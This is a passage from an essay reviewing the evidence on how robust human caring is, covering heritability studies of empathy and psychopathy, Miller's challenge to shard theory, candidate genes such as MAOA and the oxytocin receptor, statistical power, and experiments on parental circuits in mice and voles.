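But disruptive behaviour is a poor measure of callousness, because people can be impulsive and still care about others. *The Genetic Architecture of Self-Reported Psychopathy in Adults* (Tubbs, Mallard and colleagues, 2026) was the first large genome-wide study of psychopathy itself. Up to 10,558 people completed a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, and they had more mood disorders than the general population. SNP heritability was 12 to 14 percent, and no single location in the genome was statistically significant.

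The genetic correlation between psychopathy and antisocial behaviour was 0.54, so many of the genetic influences on the two seem to differ, though the margin of error was wide (0.21 to 0.81). Psychopathy had its strongest genetic correlations with borderline personality disorder, which involves intense and unstable emotion, and with substance use disorders. The questionnaire's total score, like the prison checklist's, probably mixes a lack of concern with a disorderly life, since these correlations would be surprising if it mainly measured coldness.

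### Why the DNA estimates are lower

| Trait | Source of the figures | Twin heritability | SNP heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callous-unemotional traits in children | Viding and colleagues | 64% | 7% |
| Self-reported empathy | Warrier and colleagues | About 33% | 11% |
| Self-reported psychopathy | Tubbs and colleagues | Not estimated | 12–14% |
| Personality traits | Schwaba and colleagues | 30–60% | About 10% |
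| Height, same project as the first row | Viding and colleagues | 80% | 42% |
| Intelligence, same project as the first row | Viding and colleagues | 46% | 35% |

Part of the gap arises because twin studies pick up genetic effects that SNP methods miss. Identical twins share every variant, including rare ones, whereas SNP heritability covers only common variants and those usually inherited with them. Genes whose effects depend on other genes also make identical twins alike, but a method that adds up separate effects misses most of their influence. For height, the gap shrank considerably once researchers accounted for such limits.

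Viding and colleagues doubt that interactions between genes explain the gap for callousness, because the correlation between fraternal twins in their sample (0.31) was almost exactly half that between identical twins (0.63), as we would expect if genetic effects add up. They also see no reason why rare variants should matter more for callousness than for other traits. Their DNA estimate may be too low, though. They judged that the true figure was very probably below 20 percent, but the estimate's standard error was 12 percentage points, so a conventional 95 percent interval would extend to about 31 percent.

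Twin estimates could also be too high, for instance if people exaggerate how similar identical twins are. Genome studies need huge samples, which often come with short questionnaires, and the resulting measurement errors lower their estimates. But the signal they do find for ordinary personality seems to be real. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so comparing siblings is much like running a randomised experiment. Schwaba and colleagues report that such comparisons give nearly the same results as studies of unrelated people.

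If thousands of common variants each shift empathy by a tiny amount, the value generator has already withstood many small changes, which supports the robust hypothesis. If much of the missing heritability instead comes from rare variants with large effects, some small changes to the genome may matter a lot. So far the evidence for common variants is much better, but researchers have also mostly looked for those.

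Natural selection also limits what we can learn from these studies, because a variant that destroyed people's ability to care for their children would rarely spread. The common variants in these studies are therefore mostly ones that did little harm. We can conclude that caring survives the genetic differences that are common among humans, but a random change to the same circuits could do much more harm.

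### What heritability leaves out

Heritability is a ratio. If V_G is the variation that goes with genetic differences and V_E the variation from everything else, then

h² = V_G / (V_G + V_E)

Suppose genetic variance (V_G) and environmental variance (V_E) are both 4 in some population, so heritability is 50 percent. If every child had an equally good home and school, V_E might fall to 1, and heritability would rise to 80 percent even though nobody's genes had changed. A heritability figure therefore applies to one population at one time, and it doesn't tell parents how much they could influence their child.

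The ratio also leaves out whatever everyone has in common. Genes build human legs, but the number of legs a person has is barely heritable, because almost everyone is born with two and most exceptions lost one through accident or disease. Similarly, if all humans had exactly the same inborn compassion circuit, it would add nothing to the heritability of caring, however important it was. High heritability shows that people differ genetically in ways that affect caring, but not which part of the value generator those differences affect, or whether that part has anything to do with compassion in particular.

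Heritability also cannot predict what would happen outside the normal range. Someone who hangs weights of one to five kilograms from a spring can work out how far it stretches per kilogram, but not the weight at which it will snap. Twin studies measure the effects of differences among living people. Damage to a drive, or a combination of genetic variants that nobody has ever had, could have effects out of proportion to anything in the data. Even within the normal range, severe callousness might appear only above some threshold of accumulated risk, which might help explain why it is rare.

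Fuentes and Bird (2022) argue in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure* that heritability is only a correlation and does not measure the variation that genes explain. They are right that a correlation can hide long causal chains through culture and upbringing. But sibling comparisons and adoption studies make it hard to believe that genes have no causal role in differences between people.

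### Miller's challenge to shard theory

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used this kind of evidence to argue against shard theory, an account of human values by the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. In their theory, which draws heavily on Byrnes's, the genome supplies fairly crude reward circuits and a brain that mostly learns from scratch. Values are the many separate habits of thought that a person learns under the influence of those rewards, and different situations bring out different habits.

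Miller's *The heritability of human values* argues that behaviour genetics contradicts the relatively "blank slate" theory that genes set up a few simple drives before birth and experience does the rest. He cites twin evidence that food preferences, religious attitudes, moral intuitions and political views are all heritable, the last at about 40 percent. He also points out that the heritability of many traits rises with age, when he argues it should fall if the theory were right. Brain scans also show genetic influence on the structure of the whole cortex, including the parts that supposedly learn from scratch.

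Byrnes replied that he finds twin studies compelling and sees no conflict. If people inherit different reward circuits, they will come to want different things. He expects heritability to rise with age because people take time to find ways of living that suit their drives. A child with an inborn leaning towards authoritarian ideas, for example, cannot adopt them before hearing of them. He sees no conflict with the brain scans either, because in his account the genome already sets the large-scale wiring of the cortex, which could bias what each region learns.

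He used his own tastes as an example. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and thousands of other things, and nobody thinks there is a gene for each. Genes for taste probably contribute to his liking for the chocolate, and genes that affect his sense of beauty probably contribute to his liking for the river. A first kiss on its banks would have made him like it a little more.

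Pope and Turner were surprised that Miller took them for blank-slate theorists, because they also expect values to be heritable. But they think genes have to shape attitudes to an abstract idea such as death indirectly, because the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Turner compared this to mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution probably didn't build a circuit for algebra. Genes could affect how quickly certain brain regions learn.

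Other readers criticised Miller's use of statistics. One told him that heritability could not support his claims. When Miller asked for a better measure of genetic influence, the critic offered none but agreed that human values are largely genetic. Another pointed out that most twin studies take place within a single culture, so a small effect of the shared environment does not show that culture matters little. If everyone in a country absorbs the same attitude to strangers, a twin study there cannot measure culture's effect on that attitude.

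Miller's evidence rules out a theory in which everybody has the same drives and people differ only because of their upbringing, but neither Byrnes nor shard theorists believe this. Heritability cannot decide between a brain with many specialised inborn modules and a brain that learns under the influence of inborn drives, because both would produce heritable differences in kindness. Miller's better argument is that the genome never needs to locate an idea in the adult brain, only to guide development so that the right attitude reliably appears in a normal environment, as lungs develop properly only in air with the right mixture of gases. Byrnes and shard theorists could accept this too, since they think the genome guides this development largely by shaping rewards and learning.

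To settle this, researchers would need to know what the relevant variants do in the brain. The large study of disruptive behaviour links its genetic signals to the hypothalamus, where Byrnes places many innate drives, but also to the amygdala and parts of the cerebellum and cortex, which he thinks learn from scratch.

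## Single genes once linked to aggression and bonding

Before genome-wide studies became affordable, researchers compared people with different versions of a candidate gene, one they had biological reasons to think influenced a trait. Three of these genes became famous: MAOA for aggression, and the receptor genes for the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin for empathy and bonding. If a common version of any of them had a large effect, a tiny difference in the genome could greatly change how much a person cares. Most claims about these common versions have held up poorly. But MAOA also has rare versions that stop it from working altogether, and the evidence about those is much stronger.

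### A family without the enzyme

In 1978 a woman came to the University Hospital in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, for advice about the men in her family. According to Discover's *A Violence in the Blood*, one man had attempted to rape a sister, another had driven at his boss, and a third had threatened his sisters with a knife to make them undress. Many of the men also had a mild intellectual disability. The women who passed the condition on were unaffected, which is typical of a fault on the X chromosome, because women have a second X that can make up for the faulty gene and men do not.

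Brunner, Nelen and colleagues (1993), in *Abnormal Behavior Associated with a Point Mutation in the Structural Gene*, traced the condition to MAOA, the gene for monoamine oxidase A. This enzyme breaks down serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, three of the brain's chemical messengers. In this family, a single changed DNA letter makes cells stop building the enzyme a little over halfway through. The researchers found the change in all five affected men they tested and in none of 12 unaffected men in the family. Skin cells from three of the affected men had no detectable enzyme activity.

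The behaviour was also closely linked to the gene. All eight affected men on whom Brunner's team had clinical information had aggressive outbursts, often when they were angry, frightened or frustrated. The men had lived in different parts of the country at different times, so they are unlikely to have copied one another. Still, the severity varied markedly from man to man and over time.

This behaviour seems more like poor impulse control than a lack of concern for others, and the researchers did not measure empathy or remorse. It is also harder to interpret because the intellectual disability could weaken self-control by itself. The family is therefore good evidence that losing one gene can make men dangerous to the people around them, but weak evidence that it stops them caring.

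Later cases suggest that even the aggression is not inevitable in what doctors now call Brunner syndrome. *Genotype-Driven Diagnosis Enables Targeted Pharmacological Treatment in Brunner Syndrome* (Gravagno, Bellini and colleagues, 2026) counts 25 different MAOA variants in published cases. It adds the case of a 24-year-old man with a mild intellectual disability, autistic features and night terrors, but no history of overt aggression. His mutation should disable the enzyme, and tests confirmed that his cells misread the gene. However, his biochemical tests were normal, so he may have kept some enzyme activity. In contrast, *Brunner Syndrome* (Falcão, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) describes a man who had thoughts of killing himself and others. He had also been deprived of oxygen at birth, which could explain some of his difficulties.

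Smaller reductions in the enzyme seem to have much less effect. In skin cells grown from more than 30 people without the condition, the enzyme's activity varied a hundredfold, from 1 to 100 units. Two women in the Dutch family who carried the mutation had activity within the normal range, and the family's carriers behaved normally. A related enzyme, monoamine oxidase B, has some of the same functions, and Brunner's team thought this might explain why the men's symptoms were not worse. Five patients in other families had lost the genes for both enzymes, along with a neighbouring gene, and had a severe intellectual disability.

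The timing of the deficiency may also matter. Brunner's team knew of no reports that drugs blocking monoamine oxidase made adults aggressive. They suggested that lacking the enzyme for life might have different effects, presumably because the brain then develops with abnormal levels of its chemical messengers.

### A common variant and childhood abuse

Complete loss of the enzyme is extremely rare, but many people have a version of MAOA that produces less of it. Near the start of the gene, a sequence of 30 DNA letters repeats, usually three or four times. In laboratory tests, the version with four repeats is two to ten times as active as the shorter ones. Researchers call the shorter versions "low-activity", though people who have them still make a working enzyme.

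In 2002 the psychologists Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt and their colleagues published a study of this variant in 442 men from Dunedin, New Zealand. The researchers had followed the men from birth to age 26 and had records of childhood abuse, criminal convictions and antisocial symptoms, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Gene linked to how kids respond to abuse*. About 37 percent of the men had the low-activity version, which on its own made no difference to how antisocial they were. But among men who had been maltreated as children, those with the low-activity version showed considerably more antisocial behaviour than those with the high-activity one. Maltreated men with the low-activity version made up 12 percent of the group and accounted for 44 percent of its violent convictions.

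Among severely maltreated men with the low-activity version, 85 percent had developed some form of antisocial behaviour. That group probably contained only about 13 men, since about 8 percent of the children in the study had been severely maltreated and 37 percent of the 442 men had the low-activity version. If two fewer men in the group had developed antisocial behaviour, the figure would have been about 15 percentage points lower. Caspi's team said that others needed to replicate the result before anyone speculated about its clinical uses.

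*MAOA, Childhood Maltreatment, and Antisocial Behavior* (Byrd and Manuck, 2014) combined 27 studies that had tested the idea. In men, the low-activity version seemed to make childhood maltreatment more harmful, and this result did not depend on any one study. It did not hold for other hardships, such as poverty or a difficult neighbourhood. In women, the high-activity version appeared riskier after maltreatment, but this result was weak and vanished when the researchers removed either of two studies.

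Haberstick, Lessem and colleagues (2013) ran a much larger test on young American men in *MAOA Genotype, Childhood Maltreatment, and Their Interaction*, which appeared too late for Byrd and Manuck to include. Six researchers agreed on the measures and the analysis beforehand, so nobody could try several versions and keep the best one. Maltreatment again predicted antisocial behaviour among the White men, but the variant did not significantly change its effect.

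| Analysis | Number of men | Chance of a result this strong if the variant did not change the effect of hardship |
|---|---|---|
| Caspi's team, maltreatment | 442 | 1 in 100 |
| Byrd and Manuck, all hardships | 11,064 | About 1 in 230 |
| Byrd and Manuck, maltreatment only | 5,814 | About 1 in 1.2 million |
| Haberstick and colleagues, White men | 3,356 | 1 in 10 |
| Haberstick and colleagues, Black men | 960 | Nearly 1 in 2 |

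The striking result in the third row does not measure the size of the effect, because Byrd and Manuck combined the studies' p-values rather than their estimates of how much the gene mattered. They calculated that it would take about 93 unpublished studies with null results to cancel their finding. This assumes that the missing studies would show no effect on average. If researchers were more reluctant to publish results in the opposite direction, far fewer would be enough.

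The largest male sample in the meta-analysis, with 3,182 boys, showed almost no effect. Byrd and Manuck grouped it with studies of other hardships because it measured family adversity and stressful events, so it did not count toward the maltreatment result. The choice was defensible, since the original claim was about maltreatment. *Interplay between genome-wide implicated genetic variants and environmental factors* later reported a test of maltreatment itself in a British cohort, where boys with the low-activity version were no more vulnerable to it than other boys.

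Supporters of the original claim can point out that Haberstick's team relied on adults' memories of childhood, while Caspi's team had collected observations and parents' reports during childhood. Some men gave Haberstick's team inconsistent answers in different years, although leaving them out did not change the result. The effect in the White men also went in the direction Caspi's team had found. However, according to Haberstick and colleagues, the estimated effect has shrunk from 0.29 in the original study to between 0.14 and 0.18 in later meta-analyses and some other studies.

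There may be a small real effect, but it would tell us little about whether caring is fragile. More than a third of the men in Dunedin had the low-activity version, and it made no measurable difference in those who had not been mistreated. The outcomes measured were crimes, conduct problems and bad temper rather than a lack of concern for others.

### Oxytocin, vasopressin and bonding

The case for the other two genes came largely from research on voles. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and meadow voles do not, and the two species differ in where their brains have receptors for vasopressin. *AVPR1A RS3 and relationship maintenance processes in newlywed couples* explains that a repetitive stretch of DNA in the receptor gene is much longer in prairie voles. Humans and bonobos have a similar stretch in their version, AVPR1A, while common chimpanzees, which do not form the same social and sexual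 bonds, lack it.

Researchers have also tested whether people with different versions of this stretch, called RS3, bond differently. *Genetic Predisposition and Infidelity* reports that in a study of 552 pairs of Swedish twins and their spouses, men with a version called 334 scored lower on a scale of attachment to their partner. Among men without this version, 15 percent reported a marital crisis in the past year, compared with 34 percent of men with two copies. The study found no such link in women. Another study, of more than 1,600 British twins, found no association between AVPR1A and women's infidelity or number of sexual partners.

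A difference between two species does not show that differences within one species matter. All prairie voles might need the receptor to bond, while small variations between individual voles have no effect. RS3 also comes in many lengths, and the more of them researchers compare, the more likely one is to stand out by chance.

Most genetic research on oxytocin has concerned a single letter in the receptor gene OXTR. At this position (rs53576), each copy of the gene has either a G or an A. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* describes an influential early study in which people with two Gs were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. This is a test of cognitive empathy, but other studies looked at traits closer to caring. *Association of a Common Oxytocin Receptor Gene Polymorphism with Self-Reported ‘Empathic Concern’* (Huetter, Bachmann and colleagues, 2016)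 reports a link between the variant and empathy scores in 421 blood donors, and other researchers studied how readily Chinese preschoolers helped, comforted and shared.

Two meta-analyses disagreed about rs53576, a variant of the oxytocin receptor gene. Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg and Marinus van IJzendoorn found no significant link between it and social behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Association of Oxytocin Receptor Gene (OXTR) rs53576 Polymorphism with Sociality*, argued that this was because the earlier analysis had mixed two kinds of behaviour. They separated how people respond to others in general ("general sociality") from close relationships with parents, children and romantic partners.

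In 24 samples with 4,955 people, those with two Gs scored slightly higher on general sociality, by 0.11 standard deviations. If you picked one person with two Gs and one with an A at random, the first would be more sociable about 53 percent of the time. For close relationships, 15 samples with 5,262 people showed a difference of 0.01, which is effectively zero. When Li's team combined the two categories, using only studies from the earlier meta-analysis, they also found no link.

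Li's explanation is possible, but it came after the combined analysis had failed. "General sociality" was also a very broad category, covering extraversion, loneliness, a sense of civic duty, aggression and autistic traits. It is also strange that the link is missing in close relationships. Scientists first suspected this gene because oxytocin is important for the bonds between mates and between parents and their young.

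### Why small studies mislead

Many of these studies were simply too small. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Suppose a variant explains a share q of the differences between people in some trait, and a study includes N people. The usual test compares a score, z, with a threshold. If the variant had no effect, z would be zero on average. If it has an effect, the average is approximately

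z = √(N × q)

For a result to count as significant at the ordinary level, where chance alone would produce one 5 percent of the time, z must be at least 1.96 in either direction. Because z varies from one sample to the next, an average of exactly 1.96 would give only a 50 percent chance of success. To have an 80 percent chance, the average must be 0.84 higher, or 2.80. We can then solve for the number of people:

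N = 2.80² / q

If the variant explains 0.1 percent of the differences, q is 0.001 and the study needs about 7,850 people. The stricter genome-wide threshold is a z of 5.45 instead of 1.96, so the average must be 6.29 and the study needs about 39,600 people.

| Share of differences the variant explains | People needed, ordinary threshold | People needed, genome-wide threshold | Power of a study of 200, ordinary threshold |
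|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 785 | 3,960 | 29% |
| 0.3% | 2,620 | 13,200 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 7,850 | 39,600 | 7% |
| 0.016% | 49,000 | 247,500 | 5% |

Li's difference of 0.11 standard deviations accounts for at most 0.3 percent of the differences between people, and the samples behind it averaged about 206 people. Even if the effect is real, only about 3 of the 24 samples should have detected it. The bottom row uses the largest corrected estimate for any leading variant in Warrier and colleagues' genome-wide study of empathy. A study of 200 people would be no more likely to detect that variant than to produce a false alarm.

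Low power also makes positive results less believable. Suppose researchers test 1,000 candidate variants, of which 100 each explain 0.1 percent of the differences in some trait. With 200 people per test, they would detect about 7 of those 100. Of the 900 variants with no effect, 45 would pass the test by chance. Only about one in seven positive results would be true, and most attempts to repeat the positive results would fail.

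The true associations would look much larger than they are. In a study of 200 people, a variant must appear to explain at least 1.9 percent of the differences to reach significance. If it really explains 0.1 percent, every published positive result will exaggerate its effect about nineteenfold or more, and roughly one in nine will show the effect in the wrong direction. Geneticists call this exaggeration the winner's curse. It also affects large studies, but researchers can estimate and correct it there. Before correction, the strongest variants in Warrier's study seemed to explain 0.06 to 0.13 percent of the differences in empathy.

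Testing claims about MAOA and maltreatment requires even more people, because the evidence comes mostly from the small minority with a history of abuse. Haberstick and colleagues calculated that their sample of White men had an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction that explained about 0.11 percent of the differences. They acknowledged that the sample could not have confirmed an effect as small as the one they observed.

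Journals and researchers then made the problem worse by favouring positive results. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* compared first reports with later meta-analyses. The meta-analyses confirmed only 6.3 percent of the significant effects reported in first genetic studies of psychiatric disorders, compared with 86.4 percent of those in first cognitive and behavioural studies of such disorders. Across all the fields covered, 43 percent of the confirmed first reports gave an effect more than twice as large as in the later meta-analysis.

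*Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* adds that many candidate-gene studies did not account for ancestry. In Haberstick's study, for example, the low-activity version of MAOA was more common than the high-activity one among the Black men but less common among the White men. If police arrest Black men more often for the same behaviour, a study that mixes the two groups could link the gene to criminal records even if the gene has no effect. Haberstick's team avoided this by analysing the groups separately.

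Biological reasoning was also a poor guide to which genes to study. The largest genome-wide study of schizophrenia at the time found no evidence that variants in the most-studied candidate genes were more strongly linked to the disorder than variants in other genes. According to *Major Depressive Disorder*, an expert panel at the US National Institute of Mental Health eventually recommended that candidate-gene studies of behaviour "should be abandoned in favor of well-powered, unbiased association studies". *Functional significance of some common oxytocin receptor SNPs*, published in 2025, still describes links between common OXTR variants and complex human traits as established.

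### What the failures rule out

Warrier's study of 46,861 people had roughly a 90 percent chance of detecting any common single-letter variant that explained 0.1 percent of the differences in empathy scores. It would almost certainly have detected one that explained 0.3 percent, the most that Li's estimate for OXTR allows. Since no variant passed the study's threshold, rs53576 probably has a smaller effect on empathy than that, if any. The questionnaire mixed cognitive and affective empathy, so a slightly larger effect on concern alone is still possible. Genome-wide studies measure single letters, so they detect the repeats in MAOA and AVPR1A only if people tend to inherit them along with nearby letters that the studies measure. The evidence against large effects of these repeats comes mostly from direct tests.

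None of the common variants researchers have tested seems to change caring much by itself. This counts against a strong form of the fragile hypothesis, in which any slight change to a gene for a social hormone's receptor could make a kind person callous. The genes may still be important, because comparing two working versions of a gene cannot show what happens when a person has no working version.

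Studies of ordinary people rarely include anyone who has completely lost the function of a particular gene. Warrier's team tested only variants that make up at least 1 percent of the copies in the population, and a mutation like the Dutch family's is far too rare to be included. That mutation changed one letter out of roughly three billion and left the men with no working enzyme. The common low-activity version differs by 30 letters or more, but its enzyme still works. The size of a perturbation therefore depends more on how much of the gene's function is left than on how many letters change.

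Brunner syndrome shows that losing one gene can seriously disturb how people treat each other. But the missing enzyme acts on several chemical messengers in much of the brain, and its loss affects intelligence, sleep and mood as well as temper. No one in these cases lost concern for others and little else. A better test would be to remove something more closely tied to social bonds, such as the oxytocin receptor, from the start of life. Researchers have done this in voles.

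## Experiments on caring circuits in mice and voles

In animals, researchers can kill one type of brain cell, switch it on for a few seconds, or delete a gene before birth, and then watch how the animal treats its young or its mate. Prairie voles born without oxytocin receptors still formed pairs and raised young, which few people expected. This result is easier to interpret alongside experiments on mice, in which changing a few thousand cells can make an adult neglect pups or stop attacking them.

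### Attack and care in the same animal

Virgin female laboratory mice usually look after any pups they find, while virgin males usually attack them. About three weeks after mating, when their own young would be due, the same males start carrying pups to the nest, grooming them and crouching over them. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, tested males at different times after mating. The males still attacked pups after 10 to 12 days. After 17 to 20 days none attacked and half gave care, and after 25 to 27 days all gave care.

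Virgin male mice already have the circuits for care. Wu and colleagues tested males with a genetic fault in the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose that detects chemical signals from other animals. These males attacked pups much less than ordinary virgin males did, and many looked after them.

To find the cells behind this care, the researchers looked for neurons that had just been active in mice caring for pups. Many were in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. Between 33 and 44 percent of the active cells made galanin, a small signalling molecule. Mating activated largely different cells in the same area. *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood* describes older experiments in which lesions in this area reduced maternal behaviour and electrical stimulation made mothers more responsive.

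### Killing the galanin cells

Wu and colleagues injected the area with a virus carrying a toxin gene, using mice engineered so that only galanin-producing cells would make the toxin. This killed about 60 percent of those cells on average. Littermates without the engineered gene received the same injection, so the surgery and the virus cannot explain the difference between the groups.

Fifteen virgin females that had lost more than half of the cells retrieved fewer pups and spent less time caring for them than 15 controls did, and some attacked pups. Among males tested after their mates had given birth, only 2 of 14 with these losses cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 controls. Most mothers with these losses failed to gather their pups. But none of the mothers or fathers attacked, so mating seems to suppress attacks in some other way.

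The damage mainly affected care. Fathers without most of their galanin cells moved about and fought other males normally, although they mated less. Killing about 70 percent of a different group of cells in the same area had no effect on how fathers behaved.

It is less clear whether care declines gradually as cells are lost or fails past a threshold. Females with small losses still looked after pups, and care mostly failed once more than half of the cells were gone, so the circuit may be able to tolerate a moderate loss. But only eight of the 23 females had lost half or less, and the number of surviving cells accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in time spent on care. A gradual decline could look much the same in so few animals.

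A few thousand cells are a tiny part of a mouse brain with roughly 70 million neurons, but losing 60 percent of them is a large change to this circuit. The experiment shows that care depends on a small group of cells. The fragile hypothesis requires that a small error in those cells would abolish care, which the experiment does not show.

### Switching the cells on

The researchers also activated galanin cells in virgin males, all of which had attacked pups before the operation. They gave these cells a light-sensitive channel and used an implanted fibre to shine blue light on the cells for one to four seconds whenever a male touched a pup with its snout.

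Six males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials without light but in only 2 of 18 trials with it. With the light on, they also groomed the pups at length. Light had no effect on males without the light-sensitive channel. The sample was small, but each male was tested both with and without light, and the effect was very large.

Even so, grooming was the only parental behaviour the light produced in these males. When the researchers activated the cells in fathers, the fathers groomed the pups more and crouched over them less.

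Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, found a likely reason. The galanin cells form largely separate pools that signal to different parts of the brain. The researchers activated or silenced three of these pathways, usually in 9 to 13 animals per test. They measured motivation by counting how often a mouse climbed a barrier to reach pups.

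| Destination of the signals | Effect of switching the pathway on | Effect of silencing it in virgin females |
|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey, which helps control movement | More grooming of pups; fewer attacks by virgin males; no more barrier crossing | Less grooming |
| Ventral tegmental area, important for motivation | More barrier crossing; no change in how mice treated pups | Less barrier crossing |
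| Medial amygdala, which processes social smells | Less fighting between males; females investigated a male intruder less | No effect on how they treated an intruder |

The second pathway made virgin males climb the barrier to the pups more often, but they still attacked the pups when they reached them. Wanting to reach an infant and treating it kindly therefore depend partly on different cells. There is a similar distinction in Williams syndrome between interest in people and concern for their welfare. In Byrnes's formula, this is like raising the arousal term while the other animal still registers as an enemy, so a stronger drive does more harm.

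### Cells that promote neglect and attack

Mice also have cells that work against care. In *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* (2021), Autry, Wu and colleagues identified a group of these cells elsewhere in the hypothalamus that produce a molecule called urocortin-3. The cells became active when virgin males attacked pups, but not when mice fought other adults, hunted, ate or were stressed.

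Silencing the cells with light in eight virgin males made them less likely to attack pups, and the effect persisted in a later session without light. However, the males were indifferent to the pups and did not start to care for them.

Activating the cells had the opposite effect on virgin females. In one experiment, researchers used a drug to switch on the cells in 11 females, which then retrieved 18 percent of the pups, compared with 70 percent for 10 controls. The treated females investigated the pups as much as usual, and a few became aggressive. When the researchers stimulated only the fibres running to one region next to the amygdala, 55 percent of females bit pups or carried them about roughly.

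These results depended heavily on experience. Females that cared for pups in a first session with the light off went on caring in every later session, even with the light on, so Autry and colleagues had to begin each experiment with the light on. One ordinary session of care apparently protected a female's behaviour from later disruption. In pilot tests, activating the cells in mothers and silencing them in fathers made no difference. In Byrnes's terms, the females may have learned to want the pups, although mating and experience could also alter the hypothalamus directly.

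About half of the preoptic cells that send signals to the urocortin-3 attack cells make galanin. Most galanin cells inhibit their targets, so they probably suppress the attack cells. The more recent *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* describes a wider network, in which smell, sound, touch, hormones and past experience all influence whether a rodent is in a state that favours care or opposes it. A few cells can switch the behaviour, but many other parts of the brain normally influence those cells.

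### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

Mice do not form lasting pairs, so researchers study bonding in prairie voles, which do. Prairie vole fathers also help to raise the young. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* summarises the experiments that made oxytocin famous. Females given oxytocin in the brain came to prefer a particular male over a stranger, and a drug that blocked the hormone prevented this. If bonding requires the hormone's receptor, voles born without it should not bond.

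Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, edited the oxytocin receptor gene to test whether voles need the receptor to form attachments. They bred three lines of voles, each with a different mutation, and confirmed with a radioactive tracer that none had a working receptor. Each vole lived with a normal partner of the opposite sex for a week, then spent three hours free to choose between that partner and a stranger. Males and females of all three lines huddled more with their partner than with the stranger. In the two lines whose parenting the researchers observed, mothers and fathers also spent about as much time with their pups as normal parents did.

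The result is unlikely to be a technical accident, because three independent mutations tested in different laboratories all produced it. But the mutants were not entirely normal. Mutant mothers' pups weighed less at weaning, perhaps because the mothers released less milk, and in one line significantly fewer litters survived. Six mothers, all mutants, dropped out of the parenting observations because they or their partners had died. The parenting results therefore come only from surviving pairs and may look slightly better than they should.

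Later studies found subtler problems. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work from the same laboratory had found the mutants slower to prefer a partner and friendlier to strangers. In the 2026 experiment, mutant females preferred their partner after only six hours together, as normal females did. After five days together, all 10 normal males strongly preferred their partner, but only 5 of 9 mutant males did, and 3 strongly preferred the stranger.

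Three males are too few to show how common this is. Berendzen's team may have missed such a minority by comparing averages, or two more days together may have been enough for most males to bond. Either way, lacking the same receptor had little effect on some males and a large effect on others.

The clearest deficit involves friendship. Prairie voles also form bonds with animals of the same sex, usually within a day or two, according to Popular Science's *Love hormone could be key to friendship*. Annaliese Beery, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues studied these bonds in females without the oxytocin receptor. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* (2025) reports that the mutants struggled to make friends, were not motivated to spend time with a friend rather than a stranger, and quickly lost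 track of their friends in a group. Beery concludes that the receptor matters more for particular relationships than for sociability in general.

### Sudden and lifelong changes

Drugs that block the oxytocin receptor in adult voles prevent bonding, yet voles born without the receptor still bond. One explanation is that development compensates for the loss, as it may in people born unable to feel pain. Voles that grow up without the receptor may come to rely on other signals, such as vasopressin, and oxytocin can also activate the vasopressin receptor.

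This is plausible, but nobody has yet identified the compensating mechanism. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in the production of either hormone, and no obvious change in the vasopressin receptor in the few animals they checked. They also suggest that the drugs might have affected something besides the oxytocin receptor, in which case the older studies exaggerated that receptor's importance.

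A different kind of experiment suggests that the drugs are not to blame for everything. In *Limbic oxytocin receptor expression alters molecular signaling and social avoidance behavior*, researchers used a virus to reduce the receptor in one brain region at a time, by at most 40 percent, in female prairie voles born with it, and the females then avoided other voles. A partial loss in one region should not do more harm than a total loss everywhere, unless the brain adapts to the total loss. The studies used different tests, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

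The mouse and vole experiments also differ in what the researchers removed as well as when, which complicates the comparison. A dead galanin cell sends no signals at all, whereas a vole without the oxytocin receptor still has the cells that would normally carry it, and they can respond to other signals. Berendzen and colleagues propose deleting the receptor in chosen brain regions of adult voles, which would separate the effects of timing from those of the drugs. The matching experiment in mice would be to raise them without galanin cells from the start.

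Early loss can also do more damage than later loss, as it apparently did to S.M.'s recognition of fear, and the same may be true of frontal damage in people. Voles could be more vulnerable to early loss too. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* notes that rats and mice start to produce the oxytocin receptor before birth and that oxytocin may help to organise developing circuits.

### From pups to people

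These experiments are the best evidence so far for Byrnes's claim that cells in the hypothalamus can make another creature's presence attractive or unpleasant. Both sexes have the circuit for care, including males that have never used it. But a mouse that retrieves a pup may simply enjoy having pups in the nest, and these experiments don't show that it wants the pup to be well.

Consolation comes closer to human concern. *A narrative review on oxytocin at the intersection of sleep, stress* describes prairie voles that groom a stressed companion more than usual and show matching signs of fear, a response that depends on oxytocin. Neither Berendzen's nor Long's team tested whether voles without the receptor console each other. The receptor could therefore matter more for concern than the bonding results suggest.

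Mice may also be easier than people to switch between caring for infants and attacking them. Autry and colleagues point out that killing infants can help an animal reproduce, as when males of some species kill unrelated young or females abandon a litter during a food shortage. Evolution has thus given mice two complete ways of treating pups and cells that help select between them, so a small intervention can switch a mouse from one to the other. Childless human adults do not normally attack babies, so a similar change in a person might only weaken care.

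Humans also spend many years learning to love particular people. If a single session with pups can protect a virgin female's care, those years of learning might make an adult's caring hard to disrupt, at least for a while.

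## Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

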